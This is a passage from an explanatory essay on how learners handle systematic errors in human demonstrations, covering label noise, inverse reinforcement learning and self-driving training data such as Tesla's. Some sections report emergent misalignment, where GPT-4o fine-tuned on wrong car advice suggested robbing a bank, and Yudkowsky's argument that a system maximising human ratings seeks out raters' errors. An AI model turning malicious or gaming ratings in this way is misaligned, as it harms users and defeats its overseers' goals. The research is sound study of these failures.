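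The difference was larger when the models chose greedily. On 500 test problems, models trained with random errors wrote a correct answer 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. Scattered errors usually do less harm in a vote for the same reason: they are split among different wrong answers.

Krestnikov also made the false rule more common than the true one. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of problems. At 80%, the share in the stop-sign example, they did so in 90%. The models therefore exaggerated the majority's error, though less than a perfect vote would. Random errors were much less harmful. Even when they outnumbered the correct solutions by four to one, the correct solution's share was 36.1%, well above the 20% that copying the frequencies would give.

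The same thing happened with ordinary text. Krestnikov took Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently, for instance writing "Japan" wherever the original had "France". Models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the true ones.

### Varying the share of wrong answers

Most experiments on wrong training answers vary only how many there are. They usually fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Because the model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning, these experiments provide less evidence about learning from demonstrations alone.

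In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers about coding, finance, health or law, and tested the models at temperature 0. Between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the share of correct answers increased from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless describe 50% as the threshold for good performance.

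One would expect a sharp rise below 50% if the wrong answers differed from each other, as in a vote with many options. But GPT-4o had answered at least 96% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning, so a few correct examples may have stopped it from unlearning what it knew. The results for small shares of wrong answers are hard to use. According to the abstract, 10–25% wrong answers dramatically reduce performance, but according to the results section, the effect is insignificant. Two of the three authors also work for a data company, and another language model did the grading.

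In another experiment, training on solutions that all had wrong answers reduced accuracy only modestly. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The flawed solutions contained invented formulas and false intermediate results, and all ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy barely changed when 25% of the solutions were flawed, then fell steadily as that share rose. When all the solutions were flawed, accuracy was 0.09 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was probably limited because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many correct steps, so the share of wrong steps was smaller than the share of wrong solutions.

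Training on wrong answers can also affect how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Earlier work had found that training a model on bad answers in one narrow field can make it malicious in general, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. After they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. They measured the effect with 44 questions designed to reveal malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts.

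Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to produce malicious answers by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of wrong answers. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong for subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% for insecure code. They also measured a feature inside the network, which they call the "toxic persona", that is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It was already more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, though the answers still showed no sign of malice.

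A majority vote can't explain this, because wrong health advice was in the minority at 25% and the malicious answers concerned other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that wrong advice strengthens the characters who would give it. So keeping wrong answers below half is not always enough, at least for a model that already contains such characters.

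The result may not carry over to ordinary human mistakes, though, because GPT-4o itself wrote the wrong answers after being told to. When Wang and colleagues used natural human data, models became broadly malicious only if they were also slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned.

### Strong students of weak teachers

In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak model replaces the human demonstrators and labels the data that a stronger model learns from. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023 to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises the early work, including theirs, as showing that the student can surpass its teacher but still does worse than a student trained on correct labels.

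Part of the improvement comes from averaging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the student is more likely to beat the teacher if it approximates the teacher's average prediction instead of copying each one. The analysis also suggests that students do better when their predictions are more confident, which is similar to lowering the temperature.

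The length of training also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple image-recognition network, the student, that learns from an even simpler one, the teacher. When data are plentiful, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can make it worse again, as with random label noise.

The remaining gap comes partly from the teacher's systematic mistakes. According to theoretical work cited in *Trust Functions*, students inherit these mistakes unless the structure of the data allows a correction. For example, a teacher might miss stop signs in fog. If the student represents foggy and clear stop signs as similar, the correct labels from clear days can outweigh the wrong ones from foggy days. If the teacher misses stop signs in all weather, the similar images are also mislabeled and can't correct the error.

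*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more optimistic result for models that compute a fixed set of random features and learn only how to weight them. The student's error can fall with more data at the best possible rate even if the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. However, both models in the proof have a simple and known mathematical form, and their errors come from the way they were fitted. A misconception that most people share may not have the properties that let the student correct its teacher's errors.

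### Yudkowsky's argument about human ratings

Item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal, applies the problem of shared errors to systems that learn from people's ratings of their behaviour. He describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict ratings accurately therefore learns to predict the mistakes too, which gives it a distorted version of what people want. Yudkowsky concludes that if the system then acts to get the highest possible rating, it kills the raters.

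When a policy copies drivers, the damage is limited to errors that drivers already make. A system that maximises ratings goes beyond imitation and searches out the cases where the ratings are most wrong. Suppose the true values of 1,000 possible plans range from 0 to 10, and raters score 999 of them exactly right but give 11 to one worthless plan. The average error is tiny, but the system chooses the worthless plan every time.

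In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue, one participant asks why slightly inaccurate ratings should be catastrophic. The other replies that small errors would be harmless if the ratings were roughly right everywhere, but that in many situations they are wildly wrong. A mild example is someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line but remembers the waiting as only about 30% of it. They would rate the day too highly afterwards, and nearly everyone would err in the same direction.

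The same participant points out that item 20 is conditional. It describes what happens if a system strongly pursues high ratings, and leaves open whether training on ratings produces a system that does so. The experiments above support the claim that learners pick up consistent errors, but none of them tests the claim about lethal consequences.

### Might a learner prefer the simpler rule?

The sceptic in the dialogue replies that a system might learn a simple rule such as "don't hurt people" first and keep it. Early in training, the system doesn't yet have a detailed model of how raters behave, and the simple rule is easier to find than one that reproduces every quirk of the raters. But wherever the two rules disagree during training, the one that predicts the ratings earns more reward, so training will favour it.

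In the running example, suppose one of the other 19 kinds of state is a red light, where the driver stops in 47 of the 50 recordings. If a network groups red lights and stop signs together as places where a driver has to stop, 57 of the group's 100 recordings show a stop, so the network's greedy policy stops at both. This simpler rule corrects the shared error by treating the rolling stops as exceptions.

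But the log loss is lower when the network tells the two apart. The total loss on these 100 recordings is about 68 if the network groups them and about 36 if it learns separate frequencies. With ten times as much data, the figures are about 680 and 360. If a learner's bias toward simple rules has a fixed strength, enough data will outweigh it. The learner is therefore most likely to use the correct rule early in training or when there are few recordings, but it may also miss real distinctions then.

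Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, built a learner with an explicit preference for simplicity. It represents a policy as a logical combination of small programs and starts with the assumption that fewer, shorter programs are more probable. To allow for mistakes, it treats the probability of a recorded action as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|},$$

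where ε is the noise rate that it assumes and |A| is the number of possible actions.

Silver and colleagues tested their method on Nim, a game where two players take turns removing matchsticks from two columns and whoever takes the last one wins. The winning tactic is to make the columns equal, and a single wrong removal loses the game against a perfect opponent. In one set of demonstrations, the expert clicked a random square of the grid 20% of the time. In another, which they call correlated, the expert clicked a random matchstick instead. The second kind of error does more damage because a random square may be empty, and clicking an empty square has no effect.

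With ε at zero, the learner found no program that fitted the noisy demonstrations. With ε too high, it chose an overly simple rule and treated every conflicting action as noise. A very small positive ε worked consistently for both kinds of error, although the true error rate was 20%. A learner that prefers simple rules can thus recover the right one from a few flawed demonstrations. However, the wrong matchstick was a different one each time, so the right move remained the most common. The result doesn't show that the learner could find the right rule when most demonstrators make the same error. A learner that treated 80% of the recordings at stop signs as noise would probably also ignore real exceptions, such as a police officer waving drivers through a red light.

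Krestnikov tested whether ordinary language models favour simplicity. His false rules gave wrong answers to multiplications by adding a number from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the right answer. If the models favoured simpler rules, the correct solution's share should have risen with the size of the table. The share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so it did not rise. Krestnikov withdrew his original claim that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress.

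The errors' predictability mattered more than their complexity. In larger models (474 million parameters), the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the wrong answer was random, but 43.4% when one visible digit in the problem determined the wrong answer. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct solution still had a higher probability than that wrong answer, and the models may only have become less confident in general. The effect also varied among consistent errors. The 55.6% for the single-entry table is above chance even though that rule always adds the same number, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

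His experiments cover small models and mostly artificial mathematics, where the true rule isn't necessarily simpler than the false one. In driving, the true rule often is simpler, since "stop at every stop sign" is simpler than a rule about when to roll through. The reply is most plausible for errors that the network can't easily distinguish from similar cases where people act correctly. It is less plausible for stop signs, because a camera can readily distinguish a stop sign from a red light, and the recordings train the network to treat them differently.

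## What a learner needs in order to correct a shared error

In the running example, drivers failed to stop in 40 of the 50 recorded decisions at stop signs. At least two explanations fit these recordings:

| What the drivers want | How well they act on it | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| To stop at the sign | They fail 80% of the time | They roll through 80% of the time |
| To roll through | They fail 20% of the time | They roll through 80% of the time |

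Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so more recordings of the same kind can't help decide between them. But a machine meant to do what the drivers want should always stop if they want to stop, and never stop if they want to roll through.

The Tesla users who called rolling stops natural probably do want to roll through stop signs. If so, they are doing what they intend, and the action is wrong only because it's illegal. Knowing exactly what drivers want wouldn't help a learner correct that error.

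### Why goals and errors are hard to separate

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem affects every attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Their argument has five premises:

1. A person's policy π comes from a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions, mistakes included. In symbols, π = p(R).
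2. The most that an observer can learn by watching is the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows it perfectly, so further data can't help.
3. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. A planner could, for instance, ignore the reward and always produce π.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
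5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. They call these normative assumptions.

The third premise already makes it risky to act on a guess. Suppose a decision at a stop sign earns 1 point or −1, and the learner doesn't know whether stopping or rolling through earns the point. If it always picks the same action, it may end up 2 points below the best choice, while tossing a coin would put it 1 point below on average, half the maximum loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible.

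For the fourth premise, an explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations fit any behaviour: the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, wants to do exactly what they do and always succeeds, or wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails. Any explanation contains enough information to generate the behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn that behaviour into one of the absurd explanations. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. This step assumes a programming language in which such conversions are short.

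Every reasonable explanation of a person's behavior has a counterpart in which the person has the opposite goals and chooses the actions that serve them worst. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behavior, and the counterpart is barely longer to describe.

The fifth premise is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive goals from behaviour.

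### Replies to the argument

One objection is that a reasonable explanation can be complex and still be the shortest available. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might do so using the person's real goals and errors. The usual answer is that a reasonable explanation also contains the size of every error, which absurd explanations leave out. That makes it longer unless some short calculation can derive the errors from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a calculation or proved that none exists.

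This objection does not rule out the mirror image. Suppose the reasonable explanation is the shortest, its mirror image is ten bits longer, and each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the reasonable one. But these odds depend on the choice of programming language, and no observation of behaviour can correct them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions.

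*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* raises the more practical objection that most people's wishes are obvious to others most of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, and they infer that people must already share some normative assumptions. It is an open question how many of these a machine would need, though *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* offers a guess that a few would be enough.

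The argument therefore doesn't rule out inferring goals, but correcting a shared error takes more specific information than the natural assumption that people usually do what they want. That assumption works for slips but fails for an error that most people make. At the stop signs, it implies that the drivers want to roll through.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. A policy can then learn to maximize that reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original proposal was to choose a reward function under which the expert's total reward exceeds every alternative policy's by some margin.

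A common assumption today is that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on. The number β measures how reliably they choose the better action. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality.

At the stop signs, rolling through is four times as common as stopping, so with β = 1 the inferred value of rolling through is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. Elsewhere, where typically 47 of 50 recordings are right, the inferred value of the right action is higher by 2.75 points. If the method fits each kind of state separately, the most common action always has the highest inferred value, and the method gives the same result as a majority vote.

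In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu derive this formula from a model of human error. At each decision, a person misjudges the value of each action by a new random amount, then picks the action that seems best. The model cannot represent an error that a driver repeats at every stop sign.

Some wrong assumptions do little harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a framework for working out which ones. For example, if an engineer assumes a β twice as large as the true one, the inferred rewards are half as large, but the ranking of policies stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the exponential model is robust to several kinds of wrong assumption, while the assumption of perfectly optimal behaviour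 is robust to none. But if demonstrators choose the wrong action most often, the learner ranks it above the right one, and changing β can't fix that.

A bias can even be informative if the engineer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole wherever the larger reward is, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their choice. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can work out which reward the person values more.

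A learner could also assume that demonstrators improve over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning a task. They prove that the observer can infer the person's goals in some versions of this problem and that no guarantee is possible in others. The assumption could suit novices getting used to a robot's controls, but it suits rolling stops less well, since practice may only strengthen the habit.

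### Learning the bias from data

Specifying a person's bias by hand can lead a program to badly wrong conclusions about what that person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

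Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner instead, using a neural network that takes a task and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. They tested two ways of getting around the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe:

- **Known goals.** The network first trains on tasks where the engineer knows what the demonstrator wanted. The engineer then fixes the network and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the remaining tasks.
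- **A near-optimal start.** The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner. Training then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together, so that they fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrators were programs moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One was optimal and five had biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping. Shah and colleagues also tested a noisy version of each, which chose better actions exponentially more often. They then measured how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by planning optimally with the inferred rewards. These are averages over the six demonstrators of each type:

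| How the learner models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner for an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learned network, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Learned network, no special start | 3% | 3% |

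Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The table supports this only for demonstrators without noise. When the demonstrators were noisy, the network trained on known goals did much better than the exact planner, although that planner apparently did not account for noise.

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's point in practice. Without special initialization, the network predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids 72% of the time, more often than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

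Both remedies are hard to apply to drivers who roll through stop signs. A near-optimal start assumes that drivers mostly do what they want, so the learner would tend to infer that they want to roll through. Driving tests could provide tasks with known goals, because candidates want to satisfy the examiner. But this works only if people plan the same way in a test as in ordinary driving, and a driver who stops for an examiner may not stop on an empty road. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a constant bias is very strong, and they didn't test their methods on people.

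### Causing failures on purpose

Even an observer who knows how someone plans may confuse a bias with unfamiliar surroundings. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom the rate is

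$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose two options succeed 60% and 20% of the time, and a user notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An unbiased user with options that succeed 80% and 60% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the true rates can do no better than guess which user made them.

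One proposed alternative is an experiment in which the observer makes the user's preferred option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, but a user with confirmation bias, who dismisses results that contradict a strong belief, keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, the observer can tell the two apart with any desired accuracy after a finite number of failures. But the experiment can miss a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. For example, if the user recognises every failure and only overlooks some successes, forced failures affect them as they would an unbiased user.

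These results concern mathematical models of users. An app could run such a test by occasionally showing a bad recommendation, but nobody could safely make rolling stops fail on a public road.

### A small trusted set

A more direct remedy is to have someone mark some of the recorded actions as good or bad. 2IWIL, a method from 2019, uses people's confidence scores for a small part of the data. It first trains a classifier on the scored part to predict scores for the rest, and then imitates each recording in proportion to its score. Bu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations through Dynamics Evaluation*, define the score as the probability that an action came from the optimal policy:

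$$w(s,a) = P(\text{optimal} \mid s,a).$$

Dividing w by its average over the data gives the weights that turn the mixed recordings into a sample of optimal behaviour. In the original method the learner practises in a simulator, as in GAIL, but behaviour cloning can use the same weights.

At the stop signs, a perfect classifier would give the ten full stops a weight of 1 and the 40 failures to stop a weight of 0, so the policy would always stop. The classifier doesn't have to be perfect. With two actions and a noise rate η in that kind of state, the right action wins the weighted vote if

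$$\frac{w_{\text{right}}}{w_{\text{wrong}}} > \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If 80% of the demonstrations at stop signs fail to stop, each full stop needs more than four times the weight of each failure for the full stops to outweigh the failures. At 95% it needs more than 19 times the weight, and if nobody ever stopped, no weighting could help. The trusted set also has to include driving at stop signs. A classifier trained only on motorway driving has no basis for scoring a full stop higher, and may well score it lower because it is unusual.

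Bu and colleagues point out that errors can build up over the two training steps, that people can't judge every moment of a recording, and that one score for a whole recording is too crude. For robot arms, they replace the labels with a rule. While the gripper is approaching an object, a movement gets less weight the more it deviates from the straight line to the target, and no weight beyond a chosen angle. They report a success rate 40.3% higher than with the original algorithm, which used no weights, and 13.5% higher than with simple filtering. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, but it assumes what the operator is trying to do and would reject a correct detour around an obstacle.

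### Rankings of whole demonstrations

Comparing two trips is often easier than marking every decision in them. T-REX, another method from 2019, starts from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It trains a network r to give each state a reward, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. For a pair in which the ranker preferred demonstration i to demonstration j, the loss is

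$$-\log \frac{\exp\sum_{s \in i} r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s \in i} r(s) + \exp\sum_{s \in j} r(s)}.$$

If the ranker's choice has a total of 3 and the other has a total of 1, the network gives the ranker's choice a probability of 88%. A policy is then trained to earn the highest total it can, which may be higher than any demonstration's.

Rankings can help even where error-free trips are too rare for filtering, as on the trips with five stop signs. If drivers halt at each sign 20% of the time, about two-thirds of random pairs of trips differ in how many full stops they contain. If the ranker prefers the trip with more full stops, the network can learn to reward them, and the policy can then stop at all five signs although hardly any driver did. This requires a ranker who notices the stops and cares about them, since ranking trips by travel time would teach the network to penalize full stops.

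D-REX, a successor to T-REX, does without the human ranker. Huo and colleagues describe how it first clones a policy π₀ from the demonstrations and then mixes in random actions:

$$\pi_\zeta(a \mid s) = \zeta\,U(a) + (1-\zeta)\,\pi_0(a \mid s),$$

where U picks uniformly among all actions and ζ is the share of decisions that it takes over. D-REX assumes that runs with more random actions are worse, ranks them accordingly, and trains a reward network on these rankings with the same loss as T-REX.

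D-REX ranks noisier runs of the cloned policy lower, which is reasonable where that policy is mostly right. At a red light, random actions make the car run the light more often, so the learned reward favours stopping. At a stop sign, if the only actions are to halt or to roll through, the cloned policy halts 20% of the time, and 35% of the time when half of its decisions are random. The runs with more full stops are therefore ranked lower, and the reward network learns to penalise stopping. With a finer choice of pedal settings, random actions might rarely produce a full stop, and the rankings would then contain little information about stopping. They cannot reveal the shared error in either case, because D-REX ranks every run by how closely it follows the cloned policy.

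Huo and colleagues' own method, LERP, also accounts for how much the noise levels of two runs differ. They report that it outperforms earlier methods and the demonstrations in video games and simulated robot tasks. But it derives its rankings from added noise, so it has the same weakness with shared errors.

### Outcomes and rewards

Reinforcement learning judges an action by its consequences instead of its frequency. If the recordings include a reward r for each decision, a learner can estimate the value of each action from

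$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. It then takes the action with the highest value. If failing to stop costs points, ten recorded full stops may be enough to show that stopping is better, no matter how many drivers rolled through. Because the method values each decision separately, it can also combine a full stop from one trip with good motorway driving from another.

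Reinforcement learning from the same recordings can beat copying if the rewards reflect the error and the data contain enough examples of the right action. Without such examples, the learner has to guess the value of an action it has never seen. Methods that work from fixed data therefore often restrict the learner to actions that people took reasonably often, which can bring the shared error back. For example, if the learner may consider only actions at least 30% as common as the most common one, it can't choose a full stop, because full stops are only 25% as common as failures to stop. BCQ, the more complex method in the lunar-landing tests, uses this kind of restriction.

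Real outcomes may also be too rare to help. If one rolling stop in 100,000 leads to a crash, 40 recordings will almost certainly contain none. A learner would need about 300,000 recorded rolling stops for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Until a crash is recorded, the only effect of rolling through that appears in the data is a few seconds saved. An engineer can instead subtract points for every failure to stop, which makes each recording informative, but then the correction comes from the engineer's knowledge of the law.

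In the 2025 CUPID experiments, outcomes were more useful for the recycling bin. The method most operators had demonstrated failed in every trial, and a failure that consistent takes only a few trials to detect.

A learner that can practise may also outperform its demonstrators without seeing any real rewards. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine a reward for resembling the expert with bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations. They report better-than-expert scores in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. This may work in games because reaching new situations often raises the score. But they acknowledge that curiosity can lead a learner to pursue goals that the demonstrations don't imply. Curiosity also wouldn't make a car stop at a stop sign.

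### Costs and reach

The remedies differ in what they cost and in which shared errors they can correct:

| Added information | Main cost | Shared errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| An assumed model of the bias | Research into how people err | Those the engineer already understands |
| A learned model of the bias | Many similar tasks, some with known goals | Those that take the same form in every task |
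| Deliberate failures | Harm or annoyance to users | Beliefs that people hold despite contrary results |
| A trusted set | Labels for each relevant kind of state | Those the labellers recognise, if some recordings are right |
| Human rankings | Comparisons, and practice for the learner | Those the rankers notice, if demonstrations differ in them |
| Rankings from added noise | Practice for the learner | None |
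| Outcomes | Recorded rewards or trial runs | Those with frequent, measurable consequences |

A trusted set is probably the remedy that takes the least work when somebody already suspects an error. If labellers are independently wrong 10% of the time, 22 answers about stop signs are enough for a reliable majority. Searching for an unknown error across all 20 kinds of state in the running example would take 440 answers, nearly half as many as there are recordings.

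But the people who supply the extra information may share the demonstrators' error. Biechy and colleagues say that researchers often treat raters' systematic biases as flaws in data quality that better auditing can fix. Adding raters from the same population won't help if most of them consider a rolling stop good driving, any more than asking the same drivers again would.

The choice of raters and the wording of the question could matter more than the number of answers. A driver who habitually rolls through stop signs may still know that the law requires a full stop, so "What does the law require here?" could produce a more accurate majority answer than "Which of these trips was better?" Driving examiners might be even more reliable. The designers of a reward function can make the same error if they score trips on travel time, comfort and collisions, because that score would favour a rolling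 stop at almost every empty junction.

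## Learning to drive from human drivers

Recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovery, which was already a problem for ALVINN, a network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It took a coarse camera image of the road and output a steering direction. Later versions learned from a few minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau generated the missing examples by computer, shifting each image to show the road as it would look from off-centre and pairing it with the steering that would bring the vehicle back.

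In 2018, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo did something similar on a much larger scale with ChauffeurNet, a network that planned the car's path from a simplified overhead drawing of the scene. Even with 30 million examples of human driving, plain behaviour cloning wasn't good enough, so the team moved the car off its path in some of the recordings and computed a smooth way back. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the team added penalties for both to the loss. ChauffeurNet's recoveries are easier to produce than DART's, but they are computed by a program, whereas DART's come from a person reacting to real disturbances.

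*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Yiren Lu and colleagues, 2022), also from Waymo, went further by letting the policy practise. The team trained it on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning that used simple penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation did well by itself in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combination reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone.

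Penalties like these correct only the errors that they measure, so they wouldn't discourage a rolling stop at an empty junction.

### When the car can't perceive what the driver perceived

A driver who hears a siren and pulls over is acting correctly, but if the car has no microphone, the recording shows the driver pulling over for no apparent reason. In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) call this an imitation gap, which arises when the demonstrator and the learner observe the same situation differently.

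Let z be what the car observes when the full situation is s. Many situations can produce the same z, and with enough data behaviour cloning learns the average of what drivers did in all of them:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid z) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid z)\,\pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Suppose 100 recordings look the same to the car, and in five of them the driver pulled over for a siren. A policy that samples at temperature 1 pulls over 5% of the time, whether or not there is a siren. A greedy policy picks the most common action, so it never pulls over. It is therefore wrong whenever there is a siren, even though all 100 recorded actions were right.

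In other cases the car needs to do something that no driver demonstrated. Grislain and colleagues give the example of a car that drives in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The drivers could see far ahead and went fast. The car can't see as far in the fog, so it should slow down, but if it copies the drivers it will go as fast as they did.

They first showed this in a small maze. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the learner could see only the squares around itself. The learner needed to search for the goal but never learned how, because no demonstration included a search. When both had the same view, whether full or restricted, behaviour cloning quickly learned the best policy.

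For driving, they used Waymax, a simulator built on recordings of real traffic in six American cities. They trained policies on about 153,000 scenes of nine seconds each and restricted what the car could perceive in five different ways. Some policies learned only by behaviour cloning. Others minimised

$$w_{BC}\,L_{BC} + w_{RL}\,L_{RL},$$

where the first term is the log loss on the recordings and the second comes from reinforcement learning, with a penalty of one point for each moment in which the car overlaps another vehicle or is off the road. The weights were 1 and 0.05. These are the shares of test scenes with at least one collision or departure from the road:

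| What the car perceives | Collision, cloning only | Collision, with penalties | Off road, cloning only | Off road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded data | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Its own position with a typical error of 3 m | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Everything within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
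| Everything within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A 120° cone reaching 4 m | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that the imitation gap helps explain why adding rewards improves driving policies. The penalties helped, mostly by keeping the car on the road. But they reduced collisions about as much for the car with all the recorded data as for most of the restricted cars, and they barely reduced collisions for the car that could see only 4 metres. With cloning alone, the cars with a 4-metre or 6-metre view all round left the road less often than the car with all the data. If the gap were the main problem, a narrower view should have done more harm and the penalties should have helped more.

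Another explanation is that the penalties apply while the car is driving itself in the simulator, so it also learns to cope with its own small errors. The high collision rates suggest that all of these policies were weak, although some collisions may have happened because the other vehicles couldn't react to the car.

The maze therefore demonstrates an imitation gap more clearly. Grislain and colleagues also cite a proof that closing such a gap always requires prior information about the desired behaviour. Correcting shared errors always requires such information too.

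### How Tesla describes its teachers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is probably the most widely used system that learned to drive from people. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD. Tesla describes its core as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

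That description implies a choice of which humans to imitate. The most direct evidence of this is a European programme called Golden Manual, in which trained operators drive by hand to record training data. In describing the programme, Tesla calls the data high-quality but doesn't define the term. The operators drove about 1.95 million miles without a collision.

This is a good record, but not strong evidence that the operators drive better than other people. At the minor-collision rates Tesla reports for European owners driving by hand, ordinary owners would have averaged about 1.7 minor collisions over that distance on the same mix of roads, and would have had none about 18% of the time. Operators are probably valuable mainly because an employer can tell them to stop at every stop sign, which makes their recordings a large trusted set.

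Trained operators can't supply examples of every rare situation, though. European owners drove about 8.9 billion miles by hand in the same kinds of car in 2025, more than 4,500 times as far as the operators have driven in total. An event that happens once in ten million miles would probably be missing from the operators' recordings but would happen to owners about 890 times a year. Tesla says that its training clips include critical situations that most drivers may never meet, so it probably uses other sources too. Clips chosen for their rarity may still show bad driving.

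### Rolling stops that engineers chose

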